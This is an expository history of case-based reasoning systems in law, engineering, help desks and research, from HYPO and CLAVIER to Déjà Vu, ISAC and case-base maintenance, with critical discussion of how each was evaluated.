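Prakken describes a recent student project that compared Horty's formal rule with ordinary similarity, using 15,843 decisions by the Dutch driving-licence authority on whether people were fit to drive. Copying the decision in the most similar past case gave the right answer 92% of the time. Under Horty's rule, precedents did not settle every case. Predicting "fit" in the unsettled cases gave 70% accuracy overall, predicting "unfit" gave 64%, and copying the most similar case gave 91%. The rule therefore did not improve accuracy, but it offers a better justification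 when it applies, because the authority can show that every relevant difference from the precedent supports the decision.

HYPO and CATO reported the relevant differences between cases along with the similarities, and identified which side each difference helped. A user who sees only a similarity score of 0.89 can't tell whether the missing 0.11 is harmless or a reason to reject the precedent. Like CASEY, the two legal programs examined differences one by one, but they had no causal model to check the differences against and relied on factors that people had defined in advance.

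### The cost of coding cases by hand

Someone had to read every decision and record its factors before the program could use it. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) calls this work on the traditional systems "extensive manual knowledge engineering", and the effort helps explain why HYPO had only 33 cases. Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate the work with SMILE, a program that identified CATO's factors in written case summaries. IBP's accuracy fell from more than 90% to around 70% when it used SMILE's factors instead of factors identified by people. Reading the cases was therefore a large part of the problem. Researchers have since begun using language models for this step.

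Human coding also hides disagreements. CATO had a factor for whether a product could be reverse-engineered, but almost anything can be, given enough time and skill, so a coder had to decide how easy it must be for the factor to apply. Lawyers might spend most of a trial on that question, but nobody could dispute the coder's answer within the program. Factors also lose information about degree. A tavern owner who took a few precautions and a manufacturer with strict controls would both get the "security measures" factor, whereas HYPO's eight levels could distinguish them.

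These choices can affect the results. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues later built a program that gave factors different strengths and tested it on 32 of the trade secret cases. It misjudged two cases in which earlier work had already suggested the factors were wrong. After the researchers corrected those factors, the program got 31 of the 32 cases right.

A more serious objection is that a coder can leave out a fact entirely. Suppose nobody records that the product in the battery case could be reverse-engineered. Under the formal rule, the court must then follow *Boeing*, even though a lawyer who knew the omitted fact could distinguish the two cases. The list of differences looks complete to the user, but it contains only the kinds the coders thought to record.

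Both programs also left out the date of each decision and the level of the court that made it. HYPO's cases ranged from 1845 to 1980 and came from several states, and the program treated them all alike, although precedents can lose force and legal concepts can shift over time. Bench-Capon defends this as a reasonable simplification, since law teachers often discuss cases the same way and HYPO was meant to model only one part of legal reasoning. A lawyer using one of HYPO's arguments in court would still have had to check that the precedent was good law.

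## Engineering, 1990s to 2000s: case libraries in daily use

Industry took up case-based reasoning faster than medicine or law did. In a factory, people can often try a past solution and see the result the same day, while a lawyer may wait years to learn whether an argument from precedent has succeeded. The first commercial system helped factory workers load an oven. *Fielded applications of case-based reasoning* (Cheetham and Watson, 2006) puts the number of major companies with working systems at more than 130 by 1997.

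### CLAVIER: arranging parts in an autoclave

The aerospace company Lockheed made parts from layers of graphite composite at its plant in Sunnyvale, California. Workers spent two to seven days laying the material over a mould by hand, then hardened it for six to eight hours in an autoclave, a large pressurized oven. The plant had only two autoclaves, so each load had to contain several parts, and these had to heat up at nearly the same rate. In the first stage, the hottest and coolest parts could differ by no more than 30°F. If a part went outside the limits, inspecting it cost $1,000. Scrapping a part cost $2,000 on average and up to $50,000.

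It was hard to predict how a load would heat because each mould changed the flow of hot air to the ones behind it, and moving a mould by a foot or two could put it outside the limits. One successful load combined a large mould that heated slowly with three small ones that heated quickly, which would have seemed incompatible to anyone who compared them one by one. The large mould stood at the front, where the oven was warmer, and partly shielded the others from the air, so all four heated at about the same rate.

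Lockheed's developers considered other methods before choosing cases. The expert operators could not give general rules for placing a mould, and could only explain its position in a particular load they had run. Mathematical models of heat flow had worked elsewhere for single parts, but became too complicated with several parts in the oven. Machine-learning methods needed more examples than the few dozen loads on record. The operators already searched their logbooks for a similar earlier load, and CLAVIER automated that search.

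A case in CLAVIER recorded the moulds in a load, the tables supporting them, the positions of both, and whether the load had succeeded. Operators could add comments, such as a reminder to put certain parts near the vents. Each result applied to only one autoclave, because a load that worked in one could fail in another of the same size. Cheetham and Watson point out that the cases left out the composition of the material and the chemistry of the resin. CLAVIER did not need these details because the result of a load already reflected how the materials had behaved in the autoclave. But if Lockheed changed a resin, the old cases might no longer apply, and nothing in them would show this.

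An operator planned a load by starting from the list of parts waiting for the oven. CLAVIER ranked past loads by how many of these parts they would produce, how few unneeded ones they contained, and how well their parts had heated together. If no past load matched exactly, the operator altered one of the closest. CLAVIER then compared the altered load with similar ones that had succeeded or failed. If the altered load was too similar to a failed one, CLAVIER suggested a safer alternative, or split it into several loads that took more oven time but put fewer parts at risk. After the run, the operator recorded the result and the load became part of the library.

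The record of failed loads made this check possible. An operator with a record of only successes could tell that a layout was new, but not that a colleague had tried something similar and ruined a part. Operators labelled failed loads "invalid", but they also applied the label to loads that had come too close to the limits, and to older loads once they had found a less risky replacement. The label therefore recorded the operators' current judgement of a load as well as its result.

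CLAVIER originally did more of the adapting itself. When a past load contained a part that nobody needed, the program could substitute a similar one. According to lecture slides from the University of Auckland, the engineers didn't like this, so CLAVIER II left substitutions to them and only checked the new layout against known failures. The slides don't explain why the engineers objected, but they had good reason to. Even the best operators couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar combination would work until they had tried it in the oven, so any substitution was partly a guess, and a wrong guess could be expensive. The developers found one change that was usually safe, removing moulds from a successful load, but even then the remaining moulds typically had to be moved.

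Watson and Marir report that the library grew from 20 layouts to more than 150, and that CLAVIER eventually retrieved or adapted a successful layout 90% of the time. From September 1990, the operators consulted it for every load the plant cured, two or three a day. Its developers reported that it nearly eliminated inspections due to incompatible loads, saving thousands of dollars a month. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and the operators were also gaining experience over the same period. But the operators saw hundreds of results a year, several for each layout in the library, so a bad case was unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

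The library also took little work to maintain, because operators had to record their loads anyway. CLAVIER's most popular feature was probably its printed layouts, which saved operators from drawing each load by hand for the files.

### CASSIOPEE: diagnosing jet engines from old reports

CASSIOPEE diagnosed faults in the CFM56-3, a jet engine for the Boeing 737. The French company AcknoSoft developed the system for Snecma, which makes the engine jointly with General Electric. Unlike CLAVIER, which started from a notebook, CASSIOPEE started from maintenance reports. *Cassiopee Example*, a Middlesex University teaching page, puts the original collection at 23,000 reports from eight years. Experienced engineers removed about 30% of them because they were duplicates, lacked a diagnosis or had a wrong one. This left 16,000 cases with up to 100 features each.

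The cleaning took a lot of expert labour, although the method was supposed to spare experts the work of writing rules. Mechanics write maintenance reports to document what they did, seldom with a future search in mind, and removing misdiagnoses takes someone who can recognize one in an old report. The cleaning also had a less obvious drawback. Lockheed's operators kept their failed loads as warnings, but the engineers who cleaned CASSIOPEE's records threw the wrong diagnoses away, so a mechanic about to repeat one would find no record of the earlier mistake.

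The program used the remaining cases to generate a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. It then used the symptoms in the technician's answers to select similar cases. It also drew on fault trees from Boeing's maintenance manual. Airlines around the world could email new reports, so an airline could learn from a fault that its own mechanics had never seen. Snecma could check the reports' technical content before sending out an updated case base on CD-ROM.

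It is less clear how much time this saved. Middlesex University states that CASSIOPEE "reduced diagnosis time by 50%". Cheetham and Watson give the same figure as the project's goal. Troubleshooting took up about half of an aircraft's downtime, so halving it would cut downtime by a quarter. Neither source describes a measurement, such as timed diagnoses with and without the program. The 50% may be a real result, or a target that somebody later reported as one.

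British Airways tried a similar program, CaseLine, for faults in the Boeing 747-400. Engineers might have only an hour between a plane's arrival and departure to find and repair a fault. Watson and Marir report that CaseLine had about 200 cases in early 1994 and suggested repairs that had worked before, but engineers had to treat the maintenance manual as the final authority. Cases might also help the airline defend itself against a negligence suit, because it could show that its engineers had followed a procedure that succeeded in an earlier case. That might be simpler than proving a general rule correct, though the other side could look for a difference between the two faults, as with any precedent.

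### Help desks at Compaq and NEC

In March 1991 the computer manufacturer Compaq, which had previously dealt only with dealers, began taking support calls directly from users. Requests more than doubled, to thousands a day, and Compaq doubled its telephone support staff. *SMART* (Acorn and Walden, 1992) describes the case-based system Compaq introduced to help the staff.

A support engineer typed a short description of the caller's problem. SMART compared it with the stored descriptions by matching three-letter sequences, then displayed the closest cases and their questions. After each answer, it searched again and rescored each case from 0 to 100. A score of 70 or more changed the colour of the case on the screen, but the engineer decided whether it fitted.

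Most of the work was collecting the cases. If an engineer found no match, SMART saved the session as an unresolved case, with the engineer's name and the call number. Every day, senior engineers called case builders received unresolved cases in their specialties. They researched each problem and wrote a solution, which case auditors verified and refined. A case became available to every user as soon as a builder marked it active, so some advice may have reached customers before an auditor saw it.

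Compaq also found that it needed a style guide, because two builders could describe the same fault so differently that a search for one case would miss the other. The guide covered how to phrase questions, when to use yes-or-no answers, and the order of questions, with general ones before specific ones. Certain questions, such as which operating system the caller had, appeared in every case to which they applied. Once the library had about 600 cases, the developers ran simulated searches containing random text and wrong answers, which helped the builders find cases that needed clearer descriptions.

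In a usability test in October 1991, Compaq's staff resolved less than 50% of the test problems without SMART and 87% with it. Acorn and Walden don't say how many problems there were or whether the library already contained their solutions. If it did, the test mainly measured whether staff could find them. Cheetham and Watson later reported that SMART enabled representatives without technical training to resolve more than 95% of calls, but these were everyday calls, many of which may have been easy.

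The Japanese electronics company NEC built a larger library, SQUAD, to share experience of software quality control. It served 150,000 employees, according to Cheetham and Watson. *Building Large-Scale and Corporate-Wide Case-Based Systems* (Kitano, Shibata and colleagues, 1992) concluded that sophisticated AI was not the key to its success. SQUAD's algorithms were very simple, and its developers treated the procedure for collecting cases as another algorithm, carried out by employees. NEC turned this approach into a general method with set procedures for managers, engineers and experts. *Case-Method* (Kitano et al.) reported that the method significantly reduced the work of developing and maintaining a system.

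Help desks later let customers search the case libraries themselves. Over Christmas 1995 the games company Broderbund put its case base on the web to avoid hiring extra support staff. This saved money, but an employee no longer judged whether a retrieved case fitted the customer's problem.

### Who checked the cases and who adapted them

| | Who checked new cases | Record of outcomes | Who adapted the solution |
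|---|---|---|---|
| CLAVIER | operators, by running the load | successes and failures | the program at first, later the operators |
| CASSIOPEE | experienced engineers, later Snecma | wrong diagnoses removed | the technician |
| SMART | senior engineers and auditors | solution stored, no follow-up step | the support engineer |

Lockheed had the strongest check because every new layout went through the oven before anyone could record it as a success. Compaq relied on expert judgement. In the workflow Acorn and Walden describe, the engineer gave the caller the solution and closed the call, and no later step recorded whether it had worked. A plausible but useless solution could therefore stay in the library and keep its high scores.

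In all three systems, people ended up adapting the retrieved cases themselves. The operators, technicians and support engineers could ignore a poor match, so a retrieval error often wasted only a little of their time. Developers who wanted a program to do the adapting, as in the software-design system Déjà Vu, had to make sure it retrieved cases it could adapt.

### Lessons that nobody looked up

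CLAVIER and SMART were part of work people already had to do. Operators used CLAVIER when they had to choose a load, and support engineers used SMART while helping customers on the phone. Many large organizations instead stored "lessons learned" in a separate database and expected employees to search it before making decisions. These databases were seldom case-based reasoners, but they relied on the same idea, that recorded experience would improve later decisions.

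NASA required managers to review its Lessons Learned Information System on an ongoing basis, according to GAO's *NASA* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Many did not. Nextgov (2001) reported from an earlier GAO survey that 27% of program and project managers were unaware of the system and only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it. Only 23% had ever entered one, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002), and managers complained that the database was hard to sift through and lacked useful lessons. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) found that managers learned mainly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues. They therefore knew the lessons of their own centres well but those of other centres poorly, a gap the database should have filled. The NASA Office of Inspector General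 (2012) found that managers still were not using the system, and judged it to be of "diminishing and questionable value".

Military organizations had the same trouble. For *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (2000), Weber, Aha and colleagues interviewed officers, civilian employees and contractors, and concluded that potential users saw most military lesson collections as useless. A separate search tool helps only if decision-makers have time to search, know where to look, can operate the software and can interpret the results, which the researchers considered generally unrealistic. Decision-makers must also suspect that a relevant lesson exists, and they have little reason to if they don't know that others have made the same mistake.

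In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, Aha, Weber and colleagues tried putting the lessons inside the software people used for planning. Their program, ALDS, monitored a planner's work on military evacuations. It stored each lesson with the task it concerned and the conditions under which it applied. For example, if the planner was choosing medical supplies for a tropical country, ALDS could suggest taking a third more than planned. The planner could make the change with the program's help or ignore the suggestion.

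To test ALDS, they generated plans for 100 simulated evacuations, with and without lessons, and ran each plan ten times through a program that estimated the results. With lessons, the average operation took about 33 hours instead of 40, and casualties among evacuees fell from 11.5% to 8.7%. However, a simulated user made the decisions, and the researchers had built the evaluation program around the available lessons, so following those lessons was likely to improve the results. They also did not compare ALDS with a separate search tool. The experiment suggests that good lessons help when someone applies them, but the evidence for delivering them automatically comes mostly from the interviews and from surveys like NASA's.

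Automatic delivery works only where people make their decisions in software that a program can monitor, and it requires someone to specify the task and conditions for every lesson. About 56 of the 5,120 lessons in the Navy's collection concerned evacuations, and the researchers used 11 that were relevant and clear enough to test.

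## The 1990s: similar cases that could not be reused

The medical, legal and engineering systems all relied to some degree on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions, but exceptions are easy to find. At Lockheed, two autoclave loads might differ only in the position of one mould, yet one would succeed and the other would fail. Faltings (1997), in *Probabilistic indexing for case-based prediction*, used probability theory to show that the assumption can be wrong in a particular instance but is correct on average for any probability distribution. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues more cautiously describe this as a result for simple scenarios.

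An invented help desk shows why the average works out. Half of its calls concern printers and half concern scanners. Of the printer calls, 80% need a new driver and 20% a new cable, and for scanners the proportions are reversed. An employee who copies the solution from a randomly chosen past call will be right 50% of the time. Choosing a past call about the same device raises this to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If the device made no difference to the solution, matching on it would still do no worse than choosing at random. For a single feature, the general rule is

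Σ_f p(f) Σ_s p(s|f)² ≥ Σ_s p(s)²

where f runs over the values of the feature and s over the solutions. The left side is the chance that a past call with the same feature value has the right solution, and the right side is the chance for any past call. The inequality holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. It also requires the past calls to come from the same mix as the new ones.

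The employee who matches on the device still gives the wrong advice in 32% of calls. The calculation also counts only solutions that someone can copy unchanged. Designers seldom want an exact copy of an old design, so they need to know how much work it will take to change it. David Leake therefore distinguished the distance between two problems from the distance between a stored solution and the one needed. Developers commonly assumed that the two distances grew together.

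### A close match that leads nowhere

Barry Smyth and Mark Keane, in Dublin, challenged that assumption in the mid-1990s. Their paper *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* argues that the most similar case may take a lot of work to adapt, or may even be impossible to adapt. Their program, Déjà Vu, designed control software for a steel mill, where track vehicles called coil-cars carry coils of steel between reels and loading bays called skids.

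In an invented example from the same setting, a programmer needs software to move a coil-car carrying a coil forward from reel 9 to skid 7 at two speeds, fast at first and slow near the end. The library holds three earlier programs. The similarity measure weights all five features equally and gives 1 for identical values, 0.5 for different values of the same kind (such as two reels) and 0 otherwise. The system has rules for changing the start, destination, direction and load, but none for changing the speed.

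| | Start | Destination | Direction | Load | Speeds | Similarity | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | reel 9 | skid 7 | forward | coil | two | – | – |
| Case A | reel 9 | skid 7 | forward | coil | one | **0.9** | 1, but no rule for it |
| Case B | reel 9 | reel 8 | forward | coil | two | 0.8 | **1** |
| Case C | reel 3 | skid 2 | backward | coil | two | 0.7 | 3 |

The system cannot use Case A, although it ranks first. It could reuse Case B by changing only the destination, and even Case C, which ranks last, by making three changes.

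A developer could fix the ranking by giving speed more weight. With a weight of 4 on speed and 1 on everything else, Case B scores 0.88, Case C 0.81 and Case A 0.75. But that weight is right only because the system can't change speeds. If someone adds a rule for changing speed, Case A will need one change and Case C will still need three, but Case C will rank higher until someone adjusts the weight. Smyth and Keane made the same objection to better weighting schemes. The weights would contain knowledge about adaptation implicitly, and developers would have to find them by trial and error.

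Earlier, Kolodner had proposed preferring matches that were easy to adapt, and another group had proposed a system that would learn to avoid combinations of features that had caused trouble before. Smyth and Keane considered both approaches educated guesses, because they relied on how easily a kind of match could probably be adapted, without working out what changes the particular case needed.

### Adaptation-guided retrieval in Déjà Vu

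Déjà Vu had two kinds of adaptation knowledge. "Specialists" made local changes, such as turning a one-speed movement into a two-speed one. Each specialist had a description of the change it could make and a separate procedure for making it. Ten "strategies" repaired the side effects of those changes, and they covered all the side effects that arose in the steel mill.

Adaptation-guided retrieval consulted the descriptions without running the procedures, so it could estimate the work a case needed without doing that work. It had three stages:

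1. Déjà Vu kept only those cases with features that some specialist could adapt to the target's.
2. It matched the features of each remaining case to those of the target, and allowed a match only if a specialist supported it. If any relevant part of the target had no match, it rejected the case. Otherwise it estimated the work from the specialists involved.
3. It checked which side effects the specialists would cause and estimated the cost of repairing them. Some repairs reordered much of the program, while others deleted a single step. Déjà Vu then chose the case with the lowest estimates for both kinds of work.

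In Smyth and Keane's example, the stored program moved an empty coil-car at one speed, and the new program had to move a loaded one at two speeds. The speed specialist could insert a command to move fast and a distance check for when to slow down. However, a faster car uses more power and might run out of power before it arrived. The load specialist caused another problem, because the height of the carrying platform has to suit the diameter of the coil, or the car may hit something overhead. Déjà Vu identified both problems during retrieval, found a strategy for each, and classified the case as adaptable. It then passed the case to the adaptation step, along with a list of the specialists and strategies needed to repair it.

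Smyth and Keane compared adaptation-guided retrieval with an ordinary similarity measure. For each of 45 target problems, they computed which stored case was easiest to adapt. When the library held 45 cases from a single plant, adaptation-guided retrieval chose that case every time, and ordinary similarity chose it 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight plants, adaptation-guided retrieval still chose it every time, but ordinary similarity did so only 12% of the time. The ordinary measure ranked cases from the target's own plant higher because their vehicles and locations matched exactly, even when a case from another plant would have been easier to adapt.

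The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the test defined the right answer by adaptability, which the new method was built to measure. The fall from 70% to 12% is more informative, since it shows how badly exact matches on incidental details can mislead a similarity measure. Some of the other 88% of retrieved cases may still have been useful, because the test counted even the second most adaptable case as an error.

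Solving times are a fairer comparison. Smyth and Keane gave two versions of Déjà Vu the same 100 cases, the same adaptation knowledge and the same 45 problems. The version with adaptation-guided retrieval took 120 seconds in total, and the one with ordinary similarity took 280. (They also report averages of 2.07 and 6.22 seconds per problem, but the first implies a total of about 93 seconds, not 120.) The gap was widest on the more complex problems. Some of the time saved came from choosing better cases and some from the list of repairs, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

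They also tested whether the extra checking would become too slow as the library grew. With libraries of 30 to 120 cases, retrieval took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and the time rose with the number of adaptable cases rather than with the size of the library. When they stopped the search at the first adaptable case, the time stayed flat, though that case might then need more work. These results are encouraging, but 120 cases is a small library compared with CASSIOPEE's 16,000.

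Retrieving several cases instead of one may be simpler, and it would have helped in the invented example, where Case B came second. But the most similar cases are often very similar to each other, as Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note of product-recommendation systems, so the lower-ranked cases may have the same defect as the top one.

### Reminding by surface, judging by structure

People also have trouble retrieving the experience they need. Keane's *Analogical Asides on Case-Based Reasoning* describes a well-known problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they converge on the tumour. Only about 10% of people think of this unaided. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people first memorize a story about a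 general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When told to use the story, about 80% solved the problem.

Without that hint, only about 30% did, according to *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993). Most people could apply the story but did not think of it. To find out what does bring an earlier story to mind, Gentner and colleagues had 36 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter shoot at her and miss because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any of the old ones that came to mind. Other people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how sound it would be to draw inferences from one story to the other.

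| What the new story shared with the old one | Example | Old story recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | an eagle gives feathers to a hunter who missed, and he promises to spare eagles | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters and events | an eagle gives feathers to a hunter, who later shoots her down with them | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events and plot | a country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles missed, and the neighbour promises peace | 12% | 4.16 |
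| Events only | a country sells computers to a neighbour, which later uses them to attack | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters made recall far more likely but had almost no effect on the soundness ratings. A similar plot raised the soundness ratings but had little effect on recall. The students therefore seldom recalled the stories that would have been most useful for reasoning about distant situations. In a further experiment, stories that shared only their characters with an old story prompted recall of it more often (17%) than stories that shared events and plot (7%).

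The founders of case-based reasoning had modelled it on human memory. Schank, Hammond and others had assumed that people index experiences by abstract features such as goals and causes. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues recall that the finding met "great skepticism and shock" among CBR researchers.

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) proposed a two-stage model to explain the finding. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". For each memory, the model stores a list of how often each property and relation occurs in it. The first stage takes the dot product of each memory's list with the list for the new situation, and keeps the memories that score within 10% of the best. This is fast, but it ignores who did what to whom, so "the hawk attacks the hunter" and "the hunter attacks the hawk" produce the same counts.

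The second stage compares each of the few remaining memories with the new situation in detail. It pairs each element of the memory with at most one element of the new situation, and favours pairings that preserve a connected system of relations. In the classic comparison between the solar system and an atom, it pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, because in both systems an attractive force makes lighter bodies revolve around a heavier one. It ignores the sun's colour and temperature. This stage can reject a superficial match, but it can't recover a good analogy that the first stage dropped.

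Expertise seems to help more with rejecting bad matches than with avoiding them. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Laura Novick in which expert and novice mathematicians both often began with a superficially similar problem, but the experts discarded it sooner.

This doesn't mean that a program has to retrieve cases as people do. Keane's work also suggests that people consider adaptability once they have candidates to choose from. He gave people stories that suggested different ways to tie together two strings hanging too far apart to reach at once. One was to swing a string, and another was to reach for it with a stick, which the problem didn't provide. *Linking Adaptation and Similarity Learning* (Leake, Kinley and Wilson, 1996) cites his experiments as evidence that people favour analogies that are easier to apply.

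### Learning weights from air traffic conflicts

Andrea Bonzano, also in Dublin, tried to correct the similarity measure by letting a program learn from its retrieval errors. His program, ISAC, advised air traffic controllers on conflicts, where aircraft are on course to come too close. Given a description of two aircraft, it suggested which one to move and whether to change its altitude, heading or speed. The controller then worked out the details.

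The importance of a feature varied from one conflict to another. For example, whether other altitudes were free mattered only if a controller was considering a change of altitude. *Using introspective learning to improve retrieval in CBR* (Bonzano, Cunningham and Smyth, 1997) therefore gave each stored case its own set of feature weights. The weights started equal, and the program adjusted them by comparing the solutions it retrieved for a set of training conflicts with the known solutions.

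If a retrieved case had the wrong solution, ISAC could raise the weights of the features on which it differed from the target, or lower the weights of those that matched. Both changes reduce the case's similarity to such targets in future. If the solution was right, ISAC could do the reverse to increase the similarity. In *ISAC*, Bonzano (1998) tested 11 combinations of these adjustments with a library of 126 cases, 40 training conflicts and 27 test conflicts, and averaged the results over 50 different divisions of the data.

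| Adjustments used | Errors on test conflicts |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 47.2% |
| After correct retrievals only | 37.9% |
| After wrong retrievals only | 31.8% |
| All four | 31.9% |
| All except raising the weights of matching features after a correct retrieval | **22.1%** |

Learning from failures worked better than learning from successes, though the best combination used some of both. Bonzano could not explain why omitting one adjustment helped so much. The 22.1% figure may also be slightly optimistic, because it is the best of 11 results on the test conflicts. Separate weights for each case mattered less than expected, since the best single set of weights for the whole library brought errors down to 25%.

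An "error" here meant a solution that differed from the recorded one, and controllers often disagree. Bonzano quotes a saying among controllers that if you ask six of them to solve a conflict, you will get seven answers. In a later test, nine controllers rated ISAC's suggestions from 0 to 7, without knowing which ones Bonzano had deliberately made wrong. The suggestions meant to be good averaged 5.5 and the bad ones 2.0. The controller whose solutions filled the library gave the good ones a 7.

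Some of this disagreement came from habit. One controller, who had worked mainly with aircraft at cruising height, chose a horizontal manoeuvre 58% of the time, while another, who had worked near airports, chose a change of altitude 91% of the time. Workload mattered too, because a busy controller prefers a simple manoeuvre that needs no monitoring, even if it costs the airline more. ISAC didn't record workload, so two conflicts could have identical records but need different solutions, a problem that adjusting the weights couldn't fix.

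### What the remedies cost

Developers had turned to case-based reasoning partly to avoid extracting rules from experts. But to find reusable cases, they needed to know what makes a solution transferable, and in Déjà Vu somebody had to write this knowledge into specialists and strategies. Smyth and Keane reported promising early results in a second field, the design of graphical user interfaces, and thought that many of their strategies would carry over. But a specialist for the speed of coil-cars is no use there. Missing specialists also affect retrieval, because Déjà Vu will reject a case that a programmer could adapt in a minute if nobody has written the specialist for that change.

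A less ambitious method, validated retrieval, attached a set of tests to each case. The program first found similar cases, then ran each case's tests on the target and kept the case only if every result matched the result for that case. This could greatly reduce the number of candidates, but someone had to devise the tests.

Leake and colleagues tried to have their program, DIAL, learn from experience how to adapt old plans. DIAL planned responses to disasters such as floods and chemical spills. It began with a few general rules for changing plans and searching its memory, and stored a record of each successful adaptation. Suppose it had adapted an American flood plan for Turkey by replacing the Red Cross with the Red Crescent. The next time it met the same adaptation problem, it could reuse that change with almost no effort, so it would rank a plan that needed the change as easier to adapt.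 For a problem that was only similar, DIAL estimated the difficulty from the effort the earlier adaptation had taken.

In a first test with six initial cases and five new disasters, storing adaptations reduced the effort of later ones. Leake and colleagues had not yet tested whether the estimates of adaptation effort improved the choice of cases. DIAL still relied on a user to check each plan for subtle problems, and the user could guide the adaptation when the program failed to find an acceptable one. Similarity still does not always predict which cases can be adapted. *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths*, by Leake and Ye, describes a much later method that adapts a case through a chain of small changes, guided by similarity, and includes a "reset" for when that prediction fails.

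ISAC could not adapt retrieved solutions, so it needed no adaptation rules, but its library had to cover many more situations. Bonzano had expected 30 to 50 handwritten conflicts to be enough to start testing, but he ended up with about 700 after revising the features and rebuilding the library more than once. Recorded traffic contained plenty of conflicts but not their solutions, so controllers had to supply those. He concluded that case-based reasoning reduces the work of acquiring knowledge but does not eliminate it. Developers still have to find the features that matter, although they don't have to work out how those features determine the decision.

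Learning the weights also required a library with some similar cases, because a program can only discover which features matter by comparing them. A carefully pruned library has few. When Bonzano trained his program on conflicts from real traffic, errors fell from 39% to 21%. When he repeated the experiment with conflicts chosen so that each covered something the others didn't, errors fell only from 39% to 32%.

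## 1993 to 2001: keeping a growing case library sound

Similar cases helped ISAC learn its weights, but a program also has to search the cases it keeps, and some may be wrong. In the 1990s, researchers began to study case-base maintenance, which means adding, deleting, correcting or re-indexing cases to keep a system's answers good over time.

### When more knowledge makes a program slower

The slowdown that researchers called the utility problem first appeared in PRODIGY/EBL, a planning program that did not use cases. The program searched through possible sequences of actions and learned control rules for choosing promising paths and avoiding dead ends. It tested all its rules at every step of a search, so with enough rules it could become slower after learning than before. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) warned that the benefits of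 such rules must outweigh the time spent testing whether they apply.

Steven Minton's remedy was to estimate the value of each rule and delete any rule with a negative score:

utility = (application frequency × average savings) − match cost

Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies in one test out of 20, its utility is 0.05 × 100 − 2, or 3 milliseconds per test, and the program should keep it. If it applies in only one test out of 100, its utility is −1 millisecond per test, and the program should delete it.

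Case-based reasoners have their own version of the problem, called swamping, in which searching a larger case base costs more than the extra cases are worth. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when it occurs. Let C be the number of steps a program needs to solve a problem without learned knowledge, C′ the number it needs with that knowledge, R the cost of a step, and ΔR the extra cost of each retrieval from the larger library. Learning does more harm than good when

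- (C − C′)R < C′ΔR, for a program that learns control rules
- (C − C′)R < ΔR, for a case-based reasoner

The left side is the saving in both. The right sides differ because a rule learner does retrieval at every remaining step, while a case-based reasoner does it once, to find the case it will adapt. If learning cuts a search from 1,000 steps to 100, and each step takes one unit of work, the saving is 900 units. The rule learner loses that benefit once the extra work per retrieval exceeds 9 units, while the limit for the case-based reasoner is 900.

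The time spent searching for a case can eventually outweigh the time saved by reusing it. The saving can never exceed the time needed to solve the problem from scratch, but checking cases one by one takes longer as their number grows. Faster hardware only postpones the problem. In 1993 Francis and Ram pointed out in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* that even an ideal parallel computer needs time at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of cases to select the best one.

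### Deleting cases without losing competence

If PRODIGY/EBL deletes a useful rule, it can still solve the same problems by searching, though some will take longer. CASEY could likewise fall back on the Heart Failure program. A pure case-based reasoner has no such fallback, and Smyth and Keane argued in *Remembering To Forget* (1995) that deleting its cases based only on their effect on speed could therefore make some problems permanently unsolvable. They wanted to limit the size of a library while preserving its competence, the range of target problems the system can solve.

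They defined the coverage of a case as the set of target problems it can solve, and the reachability of a target problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every problem a system will meet, so Smyth and Keane used the stored cases as a sample of those problems. For a case c in case base C,

Coverage(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c can be adapted to solve c′}

Reachable(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ can be adapted to solve c}

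In an invented example, an estate agent's program holds five cases. It can adapt each valuation with only one change, which can be removing a garage, removing a garden or changing which floor a flat is on. It cannot add a garage or garden.

| Case | Property | Coverage | Reachable | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | house with garage and garden | A, B | A | pivotal |
| B | house with garden only | B, C | A, B | spanning |
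| C | house with neither | C | B, C | auxiliary |
| D | first-floor flat | D, E | D, E | support |
| E | second-floor flat | D, E | D, E | support |

A is pivotal because no other case can solve it, so deleting it would leave the program unable to value such houses. B is a spanning case because its coverage overlaps with A's and extends into an area that C covers independently. C is auxiliary because B can solve it and covers everything C does and more. D and E are support cases with the same coverage, so the agent can safely delete either flat but not both.

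Smyth and Keane's policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases and finally pivotal ones. Here it would delete C and then one of the flats, say E. The program could still value all five properties from the remaining three cases. Smyth and Keane called such a library a competence footprint because it is as small as it can be without losing any of the full library's competence. A third deletion would remove B, and the program could no longer value houses like C.

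B became essential as soon as C was gone, but the program would still label it as spanning. Recalculating every class after each change would take too long, so Smyth and Keane used quick update rules that only approximate the true classes. The full calculation remained a difficulty for later systems. Zhang, Zhang and Leake note in *Case-Base Maintenance* that competence-based deletion traditionally requires pausing the system to examine the entire case base, which may be infeasible when data arrive in a continuous stream.

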